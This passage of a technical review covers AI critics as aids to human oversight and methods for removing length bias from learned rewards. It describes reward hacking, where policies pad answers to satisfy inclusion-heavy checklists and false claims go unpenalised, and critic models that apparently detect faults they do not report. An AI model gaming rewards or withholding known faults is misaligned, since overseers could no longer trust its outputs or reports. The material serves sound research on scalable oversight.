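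The checklists themselves probably explain more of the growth in length. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 items from 500 checklists and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a particular fact, at least three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other undesirable content. Listing facts that an answer should include is much easier than anticipating every way it could be misleading or bloated.

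A checklist can give a longer answer a higher score even when the added text includes a false claim. Suppose a checklist has ten items of equal weight. Nine each require a particular fact, and one requires that the answer contain no false statements. A short, accurate answer with four of the facts meets five items and scores 0.5. A longer answer that adds three of the other facts and one false claim meets seven items and scores 0.7. Further false claims would not lower its score, because it has already failed the only item that penalises them.

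The model's behaviour fits this incentive. Its success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on items that required including something, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on items that required avoiding something. Across training stages, longer answers to the same question tended to meet more of the inclusion items (a correlation of 0.53), but length was unrelated to success on the avoidance items.

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel to compare the model's answers from before and after training. When the panel used the checklists, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts. Without them, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the checklists:

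| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for these ratings may have exaggerated the decline. The panel had to pay special attention to factual errors and score an answer with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it directs the judges towards the weakness that the researchers suspected.

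Some of the added text seems to have been useful. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with checklists written by physicians, the trained model's score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 as its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. These checklists also mostly give points for including information, but physicians considered that information worth including. The panel's overall rating of the HealthBench answers, again made without checklists, fell by only 0.24 points.

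A weaker AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, made the problem worse. When it supplied the reward, the medical answers became about four times as long, compared with 2.8 times under the stronger judge, and overall quality fell about twice as much. Both judges sometimes gave full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part item or only mentioned the right topic, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes.

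Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between checklists and length as a correlation. They trained one model per setting and did not change the balance of the checklists to see whether the answers would get shorter. Adding items that penalise errors and irrelevant content would test this directly.

If the explanation is right, it also applies to critics. Suppose a critic is rewarded for each fault it names from a list of known faults. Each extra point in its review might match a fault on the list, and a false accusation doesn't lower its score unless the reward also penalizes wrong points.

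## AI critiques as an aid to human oversight

Developers who train on human preferences need evaluators who can tell good outputs from bad ones. If an evaluator approves a program with a hidden bug, training rewards the policy for writing such programs. One proposed remedy is to show the evaluator an AI-written critique that points out possible faults. The evaluator checks these and corrects their verdict, which then becomes the training signal. This is a form of scalable oversight, which aims to keep human supervision reliable when AI systems do work that people can't easily judge. The method assumes that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one.

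### Early experiments with summaries

Researchers have proposed using AI to help human evaluators since at least 2018. Using written critiques from language models goes back to Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained a model at OpenAI to imitate critiques people had written of short summaries, then asked labelers, the paid workers who supply training data, to list as many faults as they could in a summary. Some labelers worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt or edit.

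Labelers reported about 50% more faults with the model's help. They might have been accepting false criticisms, so Saunders and colleagues also used summaries whose writers had deliberately included a subtle flaw. Labelers found this flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones.

Help therefore had little effect on the labelers' precision but increased the number of invalid criticisms. Labelers with help made an average of 0.96 valid criticisms per summary, compared with 0.62 without it. At the percentages above, they also made about 0.39 invalid ones, up from 0.23.

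Labelers found more faults, both minor and serious, with the biggest increase in minor ones. They had no time limit and took about ten minutes at most, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have handled the extra criticisms under time pressure.

### Faults a model detects but does not mention

A critic can only help with faults it states. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their model was leaving out faults it had detected. They had also trained it to predict whether a summary contained any fault, without naming one. They compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. The first used these predictions. In the second, the model criticised each summary and people rated how serious each valid criticism was. If the model mentioned every fault it detected, the second method should have worked about as well as the first.

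The predictions picked better summaries than the critiques did, and the gap was no smaller for larger models. Saunders and colleagues conclude that models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in their critiques. They also raise a less worrying explanation, that the model might recognise the writing style of a labeler whose summaries often have faults, without detecting any particular fault. The same gap appeared in a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better than the predictions on addition problems and reading comprehension questions.

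If critics leave out faults they can detect, a short critique with no serious criticism is weak evidence that the work is sound. Asking for more points might reveal the missing faults or only produce guesses.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, applied the same idea to computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained it.

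OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. To keep the bugs difficult, OpenAI asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

The planted bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for when comparing critiques. Each contractor saw four critiques of the code side by side, three written by AI and one made from the contractors' own descriptions of the bugs. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any serious problems, and whether it reported false or trivial ones. They also gave an overall rating, with instructions to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques.

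McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how contractors would rank the critiques overall, then trained the critic with reinforcement learning to earn a high reward. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to check for, so the reward model learned from less reliable data.

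### A search that rewards extra points

After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT was cautious. It made few false claims but missed bugs that a less selective critic would have caught. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search procedure, called Force Sampling Beam Search, that runs each time the critic reviews a piece of code. A critique consists of highlighted passages of code, each followed by a comment, and the search makes the critic keep adding them:

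1. The critic starts by highlighting a passage and writes four candidate critiques.
2. The reward model picks the best two.
3. The critic extends each of these in four different ways, highlighting another passage each time, which gives eight new candidates.
4. The critic and the reward model repeat steps 2 and 3 twice more, for a total of 28 candidates.

The search then chooses the candidate with the highest value of

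$$r+\lambda h$$

where *r* is the reward, *h* is the number of highlighted passages, and λ is a modifier that the developer sets. Suppose one candidate has a reward of 1.0 and two highlighted passages, while another has a reward of 0.4 and five. If λ is 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If λ is 0.3, the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6.

This formula is designed to favour longer critiques, but it counts highlighted passages rather than words, so padding a comment doesn't increase the second term. Padding could still increase the first term, because the reward model learned from human ratings. A critique could also score higher by highlighting correct code, and only the reward model discourages this. McAleese and colleagues tried four values of λ, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlighted passages. Their standard version used the value that averaged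 four passages.

### The trade-off between missed bugs and false alarms

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and bugs that didn't exist.

Suppose that each claim in a critique has a 20% chance of identifying the most important bug and a 30% chance of being false, and that the claims are independent. A critique with *n* claims then identifies the bug with probability $1-0.8^n$ and contains $0.3n$ false claims on average.

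| Claims | Chance of catching the bug | Expected false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 89% | 3.0 |

The second claim raises the chance of catching the bug by 16 percentage points and the fifth by only 8, but each adds the same 0.3 false claims. The returns would diminish even faster if the critic made its most promising claims first.

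A person can improve this trade-off by filtering the claims. In one test, contractors wrote critiques by editing CriticGPT's, more often deleting its comments than adding their own. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's but contained fewer false or trivial claims, a better balance than the AI critics achieved alone at any setting of the search. Suppose a person edits a five-claim critique from the illustration, deleting half of the false claims and one in ten of the claims that identify the bug. The critique would still catch the bug 63% of the time, with 0.75 false claims instead of 1.5.

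Contractors working alone made the fewest false claims but caught fewer bugs, despite spending a median of about 50 minutes per task. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. Other contractors preferred the AI's critiques to the human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring bugs. Length bias may have contributed to that preference, although the instructions asked for concise critiques and the raters could see a description of the known bug.

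CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a human had rated flawless. Contractors who reviewed the flagged answers agreed in 24% of cases that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor rated supposedly flawless answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This suggests that the critic was useful, but that about three-quarters of its flags revealed no serious problem. Most of these tasks did not involve code, although CriticGPT's training as a critic had used only code.

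McAleese and colleagues could not establish which balance between missed bugs and false alarms produces the best trained model. They would have had to collect a separate set of human judgements at each balance, train a policy on each set and compare the policies, which was too expensive. They assumed that helping contractors catch more bugs would improve the training data, but acknowledged that critics might introduce consistent biases.

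### How scientists rated AI reviews in 2026

CriticGPT is two years old, and newer AI critics can make several points about a long scientific paper with fairly few errors. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 review points from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers could search the web and read each paper's supplementary files and code.

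The scientists first judged whether each point was correct. They rated the significance of correct points from 0 to 2, and for those with at least some significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A point was "fully positive" if it was correct, had the highest significance and came with enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

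| Reviewer | Correct points | Mean significance of correct points | Fully positive points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers made more errors than the best human reviewer, but their correct points were more important. Only GPT-5.2 beat the best human by a statistically significant margin on the share of fully positive points.

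Length complicates this comparison. The researchers limited AI reviews to five points. These reviews averaged 4.2 points, while human reviews averaged 8.8. The limit probably raised the AI reviewers' percentages, although Kim, Yoon and colleagues describe it as a stricter standard. A reviewer limited to five points can leave out minor ones, while a human who also lists typos and small corrections lowers their own percentage. The top-rated humans contributed more in total, as their points received 544 fully positive ratings across the study, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2's.

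Some of the AI reviewers' mistakes were much easier to check than others. One AI review criticised an air-quality paper for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper described such a correction and gave the equation. Anyone who searched the paper carefully could have rejected this claim. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not document its analysis in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. This was true, but an expert considered it irrelevant because researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep that information internal. A non-specialist evaluator would probably have accepted the objection.

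Several AI critics raise more points than one, but they also repeat each other. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired points from two AI reviews of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same criticism, compared with 3% for two human reviews. These figures exaggerate the difference, because shorter reviews produce a higher share of matching pairs even when they don't overlap more. Three AI reviewers together still covered 46% of a human reviewer's points, compared with 27% for one.

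Kim, Yoon and colleagues also built an automated benchmark from the scientists' ratings. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's points that another AI judges fully positive, and recall is the share of the fully positive human points that the AI reviewer also makes. F1, which combines the two, can also serve as a training reward for critics. The table compares some reviewers that use the same models but make different numbers of points.

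| AI reviewer | Points per paper | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, at most 5 points | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.4, at most 15 points | 7.4 | 95.5% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, at most 5 points | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenAIReview, no limit | 18.6 | 57.6% | 41.0% |

With the higher limit, GPT-5.4 made twice as many points and found many more of the known faults, without losing precision. It had averaged fewer than five points under the lower limit, so the limit may have made it unnecessarily selective. The usual trade-off between finding more faults and staying precise may therefore not apply until the critic has reported all the faults it is confident about.

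The Claude results suggest that going beyond that point can lower precision for little gain in recall. OpenAIReview, a separate reviewing service, made four times as many points, but its recall was only two percentage points higher. About eight of its points per paper fell short of the fully positive standard, compared with one or two for the limited version. The services differ in other ways, so the extra points may not be the only cause of the lower precision. The benchmark's recall measure also leaves out real faults that no human reviewer found.

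### OpenAI's later code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer code reviewer that OpenAI uses on all its own code changes. Unlike CriticGPT, it can explore the whole code base and run programs. In tests, these abilities helped a model catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

When they had to choose between the two, Trębacz and colleagues put precision first, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want the expected benefit of each comment to exceed its cost:

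$$pS-V-(1-p)F>0$$

Here *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the cost saved if it is, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the damage done by a false alarm. Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth making:

$$p>\frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose that checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. If the bug would waste two hours, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 12% chance of being right. If the bug would waste 15 minutes, the chance has to be over 60%. If it would waste less than five minutes, the comment isn't worth making even if the reviewer is certain. The best length for a critique therefore depends on how serious the possible faults are, and a fixed bonus for each highlighted passage doesn't adjust for this.

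Trębacz and colleagues argue that an automated checker used in training should have the opposite priorities. It can be over-sensitive in order to catch more mistakes, since no developer has to read its false alarms. A critic that helps people label training data falls between these two cases, because its claims affect the training signal but a person still has to check them.

Developers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Sun and colleagues' GitHub study found much lower rates for older AI tools, but the figures are not directly comparable, partly because OpenAI's developers often had the company's coding agent, Codex, make the changes. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. That would be especially mistaken with this reviewer, because OpenAI accepted some missed bugs in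 exchange for fewer false alarms.

### The cost of false claims when time is short

The labelers and contractors in OpenAI's early studies had plenty of time, but many evaluators don't. In the illustration, suppose an evaluator has time to check only two claims. If they pick two at random from a critique with five claims, they have a 36% chance of confirming the key bug, the same as if the critique had contained only two. They must also decide what to do with the other three claims, of which 0.9 are false on average. Accepting them unchecked adds errors to the verdict, and ignoring them makes the extra length useless. Putting the most promising claims first would help, and Saunders and colleagues did this by sorting the model's critiques by their predicted helpfulness.

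False alarms are already a practical problem in computer security. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, most AI security tools report so many false and minor problems that security teams spend significant time sorting through them.

Critics can make checking easier by pointing to the evidence. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, using debt cases from Los Angeles. Court attorneys there spend an average of about four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the relevant passage from the files. They had 66 law students review cases with or without it, allowing at most ten minutes per case.

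Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. On the requirement about the date of the last payment, 57% of their rejections were justified, versus 41% without the assistant, and they found slightly more of the real defects. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but sometimes followed a wrong recommendation in cases that unassisted students got right. The assistant worked through a fixed list of requirements, so it could not keep adding objections as an open-ended critic could.

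Extra explanation can make a wrong claim more convincing. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, tested several forms of AI help with fact-checking. It focused on 280 sentences where the AI was least confident and was right only about 60% of the time. People working alone were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall.

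These versions differed in content as well as length, so the experiment shows only that more help is not always better. In a later round, after people had gained practice, the quotations no longer improved accuracy, and a version with the AI's verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than they were without help.

Giving people time to investigate doesn't always solve the problem either. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, participants researched an older GPT-4 model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In the other, reading arguments for both possible answers helped participants when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

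Debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, has worked better in some settings. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3%, when they relied on their prior beliefs, to 57.6%. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed.

A single critique may help a judge about as much as a longer debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI defend its answer to a coding or logic problem while another criticised it, and a weaker AI judged whether the answer was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The first critique gave almost all of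 the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

When the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues consider such approvals the more important error to prevent in training, because they reward the policy for flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward. A critic's false claims mostly lead to correct answers being rejected, which is a reason to tolerate more false claims in training than in a tool for developers. But this argument is weaker when people choose between two answers to provide data for a reward model, because if a false claim makes an evaluator reject the better answer, the worse one becomes the preferred example.

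## Methods for removing length from a learned reward

Developers can correct a length bias by adjusting a reward model's scores, training the reward model differently, changing how they train the policy, or editing the reward model's internal state. Every correction depends on an estimate of how much of the score comes from length alone, and a bad estimate can make the reward worse.

### How to detect a length preference

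The simplest statistic is the correlation between reward and length across all responses to all prompts. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured it for 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired good and bad responses. The average absolute correlation was 0.29.

Pooling the prompts can mislead, because some prompts need longer responses and may also get higher rewards. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a simple question and two to a complex one:

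| Question | Length (words) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 50 | 1.0 |
| Simple | 150 | 0.8 |
| Complex | 400 | 3.0 |
| Complex | 500 | 2.8 |

Across all four answers, the correlation between length and reward is 0.93, yet the model prefers the shorter answer to each question. A straight line fitted to these points has a slope of about 0.005 per word. Subtracting this length effect from the rewards would widen the shorter answer's lead from 0.2 to about 0.7.

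Real reward models can show a similar reversal. AllenAI-Llama-8B, one of the recent models in *One Bias After Another*, had a pooled correlation of 0.37 on RewardBench 2, but its average correlation among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt was −0.06. The two benchmarks contain different prompts, but the contrast shows that a pooled correlation is a poor guide to how a model chooses between two answers to one question.

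Correlation within a prompt is more relevant to best-of-N, which compares only responses to the same prompt. Like any correlation, it can't separate bias from quality. Matched pairs that differ only in length come closest to measuring the bias itself. Examples are the expanded mathematics solutions in *One Bias After Another* and the double rewrites by Reber and colleagues, although both depend on how well a language model rewrites the responses.

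An easier check is to split ordinary preference data by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response, then measure the reward model's accuracy on each group. A model that always picked the longer response would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

### A fixed penalty for every token

The oldest correction subtracts a constant amount for each token or character:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\alpha\,|y|$$

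Here |*y*| is the length of the response and α is the size of the penalty. Singhal and colleagues tried this penalty in 2023, setting α from the spread of the rewards. *ODIN* (2024) points out that removing the correlation between reward and length would also require knowing how the two vary together, which changes with the policy's outputs. It therefore treats α as a constant and tunes it by hand.

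The right constant also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Huang and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.001 per character, which subtracts one point from the score of a 1,000-character response. On RewardBench 2, the average gap between good and bad responses was 2.8 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 10.7 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, so one point is almost four times as large a share of the gap for the first model.

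In their tests, this penalty lowered the average pooled correlation only from 0.29 to 0.21. It made some models prefer shorter responses and had almost no effect on others whose rewards covered a wide range. They also used reward models to rank chatbots, five of which they asked to answer normally, in as much detail as possible, and as concisely as possible. The win rates that the reward model Eurus-RM-7B gave these five chatbots varied by 38% across the three instructions with the penalty, and by 12% with the calibration method described next.

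A fixed penalty assumes that every extra token inflates the reward by the same amount, regardless of the prompt or how long the response already is. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method by Bu and colleagues that relaxes the assumption about prompts by having a model analyse the prompt and adjust the reward accordingly.

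### Calibration against a fitted curve

Huang and colleagues replaced the constant slope with a curve that they fitted to the reward model's own scores. They assume that a reward is the sum of the true quality and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+b(|y|)$$

They estimate the bias in four steps:

1. Score a large set of responses and record each one's length and reward.
2. For each response, take the ones closest to it in length and fit a straight line to their rewards, giving the nearest lengths the most weight. In the larger experiments, this group was a third of the dataset.
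3. Repeat the fit several times, giving less weight to responses whose rewards are far from the line.
4. Subtract the line's value at the response's own length from its reward.

Because each response has its own line, the lines together trace a curve. The method needs no new labels and no retraining, and calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. It reduced the average pooled correlation on RewardBench from 0.29 to 0.02. Combined with the fixed penalty, it raised the RewardBench scores of the 33 models by an average of 3.11 points. Four models got worse, by about one point at most.

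Part of that gain probably arises because the benchmark favours short responses. Huang and colleagues report that always picking the shorter response gives 60% accuracy on RewardBench, and 90% on its hardest set of chat questions. A correction that made a model favour short responses would therefore raise its score there even if it overcorrected. When Huang and colleagues varied the strength of the correction, the largest average gain came from subtracting 1.4 times the fitted estimate of the bias.

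The method assumes that responses of different lengths have the same true quality on average. If longer responses really are better on average, the fitted curve includes the extra quality, and subtracting the curve removes it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail for some prompts, such as requests for a concise answer. They therefore let the developer multiply the curve by a constant γ before subtracting it.

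They also used corrected rewards to label training data for two chatbots, each paired with two reward models. In all four combinations, the chatbot's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 7 to 10 points higher than with uncorrected rewards. Its responses were 15% to 24% shorter.

### An example of overcorrection

Suppose a reward model gives a 400-word critique a score of 2.0 and a 200-word critique of the same paper a score of 1.7. A line fitted to score against length for many other critiques rises by 0.002 per word. The table compares subtracting the full 0.002 per word from each score with subtracting half of it.

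| Correction | 400-word critique | 200-word critique |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.002 per word | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Subtract 0.001 per word | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The full correction puts the shorter critique ahead, which is right if the whole slope is bias. But if half of the slope reflects real content, such as additional correct review points, then only 0.001 per word is bias and the longer critique should stay ahead. The order switches once the deduction exceeds 0.0015 per word, so a modest error in the estimate is enough to reverse it and make best-of-N discard the better critique every time.

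The fitted line has the same slope in both cases, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them, but matched pairs of critiques with and without padding could. If adding 200 words of padding raises the reward by 0.2 on average, padding accounts for 0.001 per word of the slope, and the rest must come from something else. The developer could then set γ to 0.5.

### Separate outputs for quality and length

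Corrections made while training the reward model can use people's recorded choices as well as the scores. *ODIN* gives the reward model two output layers that share the same internal features, one for quality ($r^Q$) and one for length ($r^L$). The sum of the two has to predict which response people chose, as in ordinary training. An additional loss pushes the outputs apart:

$$\left|\rho(r^Q,|y|)\right|-\rho(r^L,|y|)$$

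where ρ is the correlation across a batch of training examples. The loss is lowest, at −1, when the length output follows length perfectly and the quality output is uncorrelated with it. A further term keeps the weights of the two layers at right angles, so that they draw on different features. After training, the developer discards the length output and uses only the quality output as the reward.

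The researchers tested this on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and ranked by humans, with a 7-billion-parameter model that is now very dated. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

The correction raised accuracy from 39.3% to 45.4% on pairs where people had preferred the shorter response, which is still worse than guessing, and lowered it from 86.8% to 82.4% where they had preferred the longer one. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that the corrected model picked the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% before the correction. Most of the preference for longer responses therefore remained, even though the pooled correlation was close to zero.

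*ODIN* also trained policies on the corrected reward and compared them with policies trained on an ordinary reward with a fixed penalty, whose answers had a similar average length. Eight students judged answers to 60 prompts at each length and preferred those from the ODIN policies. Because the average lengths were similar, the students' preference for longer or shorter answers could not explain the result.

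ODIN assumes that any part of the reward that varies with length across the training data is separate from quality. If better responses tend to be longer, the length output can include some of the reward for their quality, which is lost when the developer discards that output.

### A fitted curve inside the training loop

ODIN's correlation measures only how closely reward and length follow a straight line. Zhao and colleagues let the relationship take any shape. They first train an ordinary reward model without removing its length bias. They then train a small network that takes only a response's length as input and learns a curve whose values correlate with the reward model's scores. Finally, they alternate between training the two models, switching every eight steps. They update the small network's curve, and they train the reward model to predict people's choices while reducing the correlation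 between its scores and the curve.

The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. A fixed penalty per token would therefore overcorrect long responses. Suppose the reward rises by 1 point over the first 100 tokens and then stays level. A penalty of 0.01 per token would cancel the rise, but it would also subtract another 4 points from a 500-token response for the 400 tokens that added no reward.

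The comparison used a set of conversations in which people had preferred the longer response in 58% of pairs. The table gives results for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. The last column is calculated from the other two and the 58% figure.

| Method | Accuracy, longer preferred | Accuracy, shorter preferred | Picks the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
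| Fixed penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |

With the fitted curve, the reward model picked the longer response about as often as people did, and its overall accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. The model may still have a length bias, because the people who made the choices may have had one too.

In best-of-8 selection, the fitted curve raised the length-adjusted win rate from 68.3% to 72.6%, compared with 71.4% for ODIN. The ordinary win rate also rose, from 73.8% to 76.4%, although the selected responses were shorter. The rise in the ordinary win rate is better evidence of an improvement, because any bias toward longer responses in the GPT-4 judge would have lowered it.

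The small network has no information about quality, so it can't separate a bonus for padding from a bonus for content. The steep rise up to 100 tokens may be partly justified, because very short answers often leave out something the user needs. Zhao and colleagues themselves question whether people's preferences are independent of length, since people often want detailed explanations and sometimes ask for them.

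### Causal regularisation

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition, under which an ideal reward would stay the same if only the response's length changed. Training for this directly would require matched versions of every response, which are hard to make. They therefore require the reward to be statistically independent of length, a weaker condition that follows from the definition under their causal assumptions.

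They sort the responses into *M* length bins and add a penalty to the usual preference loss:

$$\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}\left(P_m,P_{m'}\right)$$

$P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin *m*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. Unlike a correlation, it also detects when two bins have the same average reward but different spreads.

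A second version applies the penalty separately to the responses people chose and those they rejected. Chosen responses can then score higher overall even if they are longer on average, provided length doesn't affect the score within each group. This keeps some of the legitimate connection between length and quality that the first version removes.

The researchers trained Llama-3 8B policies on both versions and plotted win rate against length. Both did better than an ordinary reward model with a fixed penalty. As the researchers raised λ, the reward model ranked shorter responses higher. The plots don't show whether the strongest settings removed the bias or created one in favour of short responses, because the test included no matched pairs.

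The researchers state that independence from length is necessary but not sufficient for the ideal reward. A reward can be independent of length and still give a bonus for padding, if the longer responses have worse content that offsets the bonus.

### A length term in direct preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on recorded comparisons without a separate reward model, so there is no explicit score from which to subtract a length penalty. It treats the policy's probabilities as an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which rises as training makes a response more likely than it was under the reference model. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that ordinary DPO roughly doubled the length of a small model's answers. In their dialogue data, the preferred answers were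 on average only four tokens longer than the rejected ones (80 versus 76).

Their solution adds a cost of α per token to the standard training objective. The best policy for the new objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\alpha|y|+\text{a constant for each prompt}$$

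The constant cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards. The training loss for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$ becomes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}+\alpha|y_c|-\alpha|y_r|\right)$$

The last two terms change how much the policy learns from each pair. If α is 0.01 and the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, these terms add 0.5. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the other terms are zero. The size of the update is then proportional to 1 − σ(0.5), or 0.38, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the figure is 0.62. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which people preferred the shorter response.

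With this term, the answers stayed close in length to the starting model's, and GPT-4's preference for them hardly changed. Park and colleagues also compared these policies with ordinary DPO policies of equal length, which they had kept short with a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model. With the length term, the win rate was nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries.

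Unlike calibration, this method does not estimate the bias. It treats *r* as the reward behind people's choices and subtracts a penalty for length, so the developer decides how much quality to trade for brevity. A later paper, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), argues that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, so it changes how DPO calculates a response's likelihood. Outputs became 10% to 40% shorter and performance improved.

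### Length-controlled win rates

Chatbot rankings that rely on AI judges have the same problem, since a developer can climb the ranking by making a model wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the statistical adjustment behind the length-adjusted win rates that Huang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues reported. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the model's response and a baseline response. In simplified form, the probability that the judge prefers model *m* on instruction *x* is

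$$\sigma\left(a_m+c_x+d\,\Delta\text{length}\right)$$

Borisov and colleagues explain that the adjusted win rate leaves out the length term. If a model's only advantage is that its longer responses add 0.6 inside the brackets, its ordinary win rate is 65% and its adjusted win rate is 50%.

The length adjustment raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the adjustment improves comparisons between whole chatbots. It can't directly correct a training reward, because its regression uses as inputs which model wrote each response and which instruction the response answered.

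The adjustment also assumes that the effect of length is separate from the model's quality. If a chatbot writes more because it gives more useful information, the regression may count some of that benefit as an effect of length. A policy trained to be brief could then look better than it is, which is a reason to read the adjusted win rates in these studies alongside the ordinary ones.

### Removing a direction from the reward model's internal state

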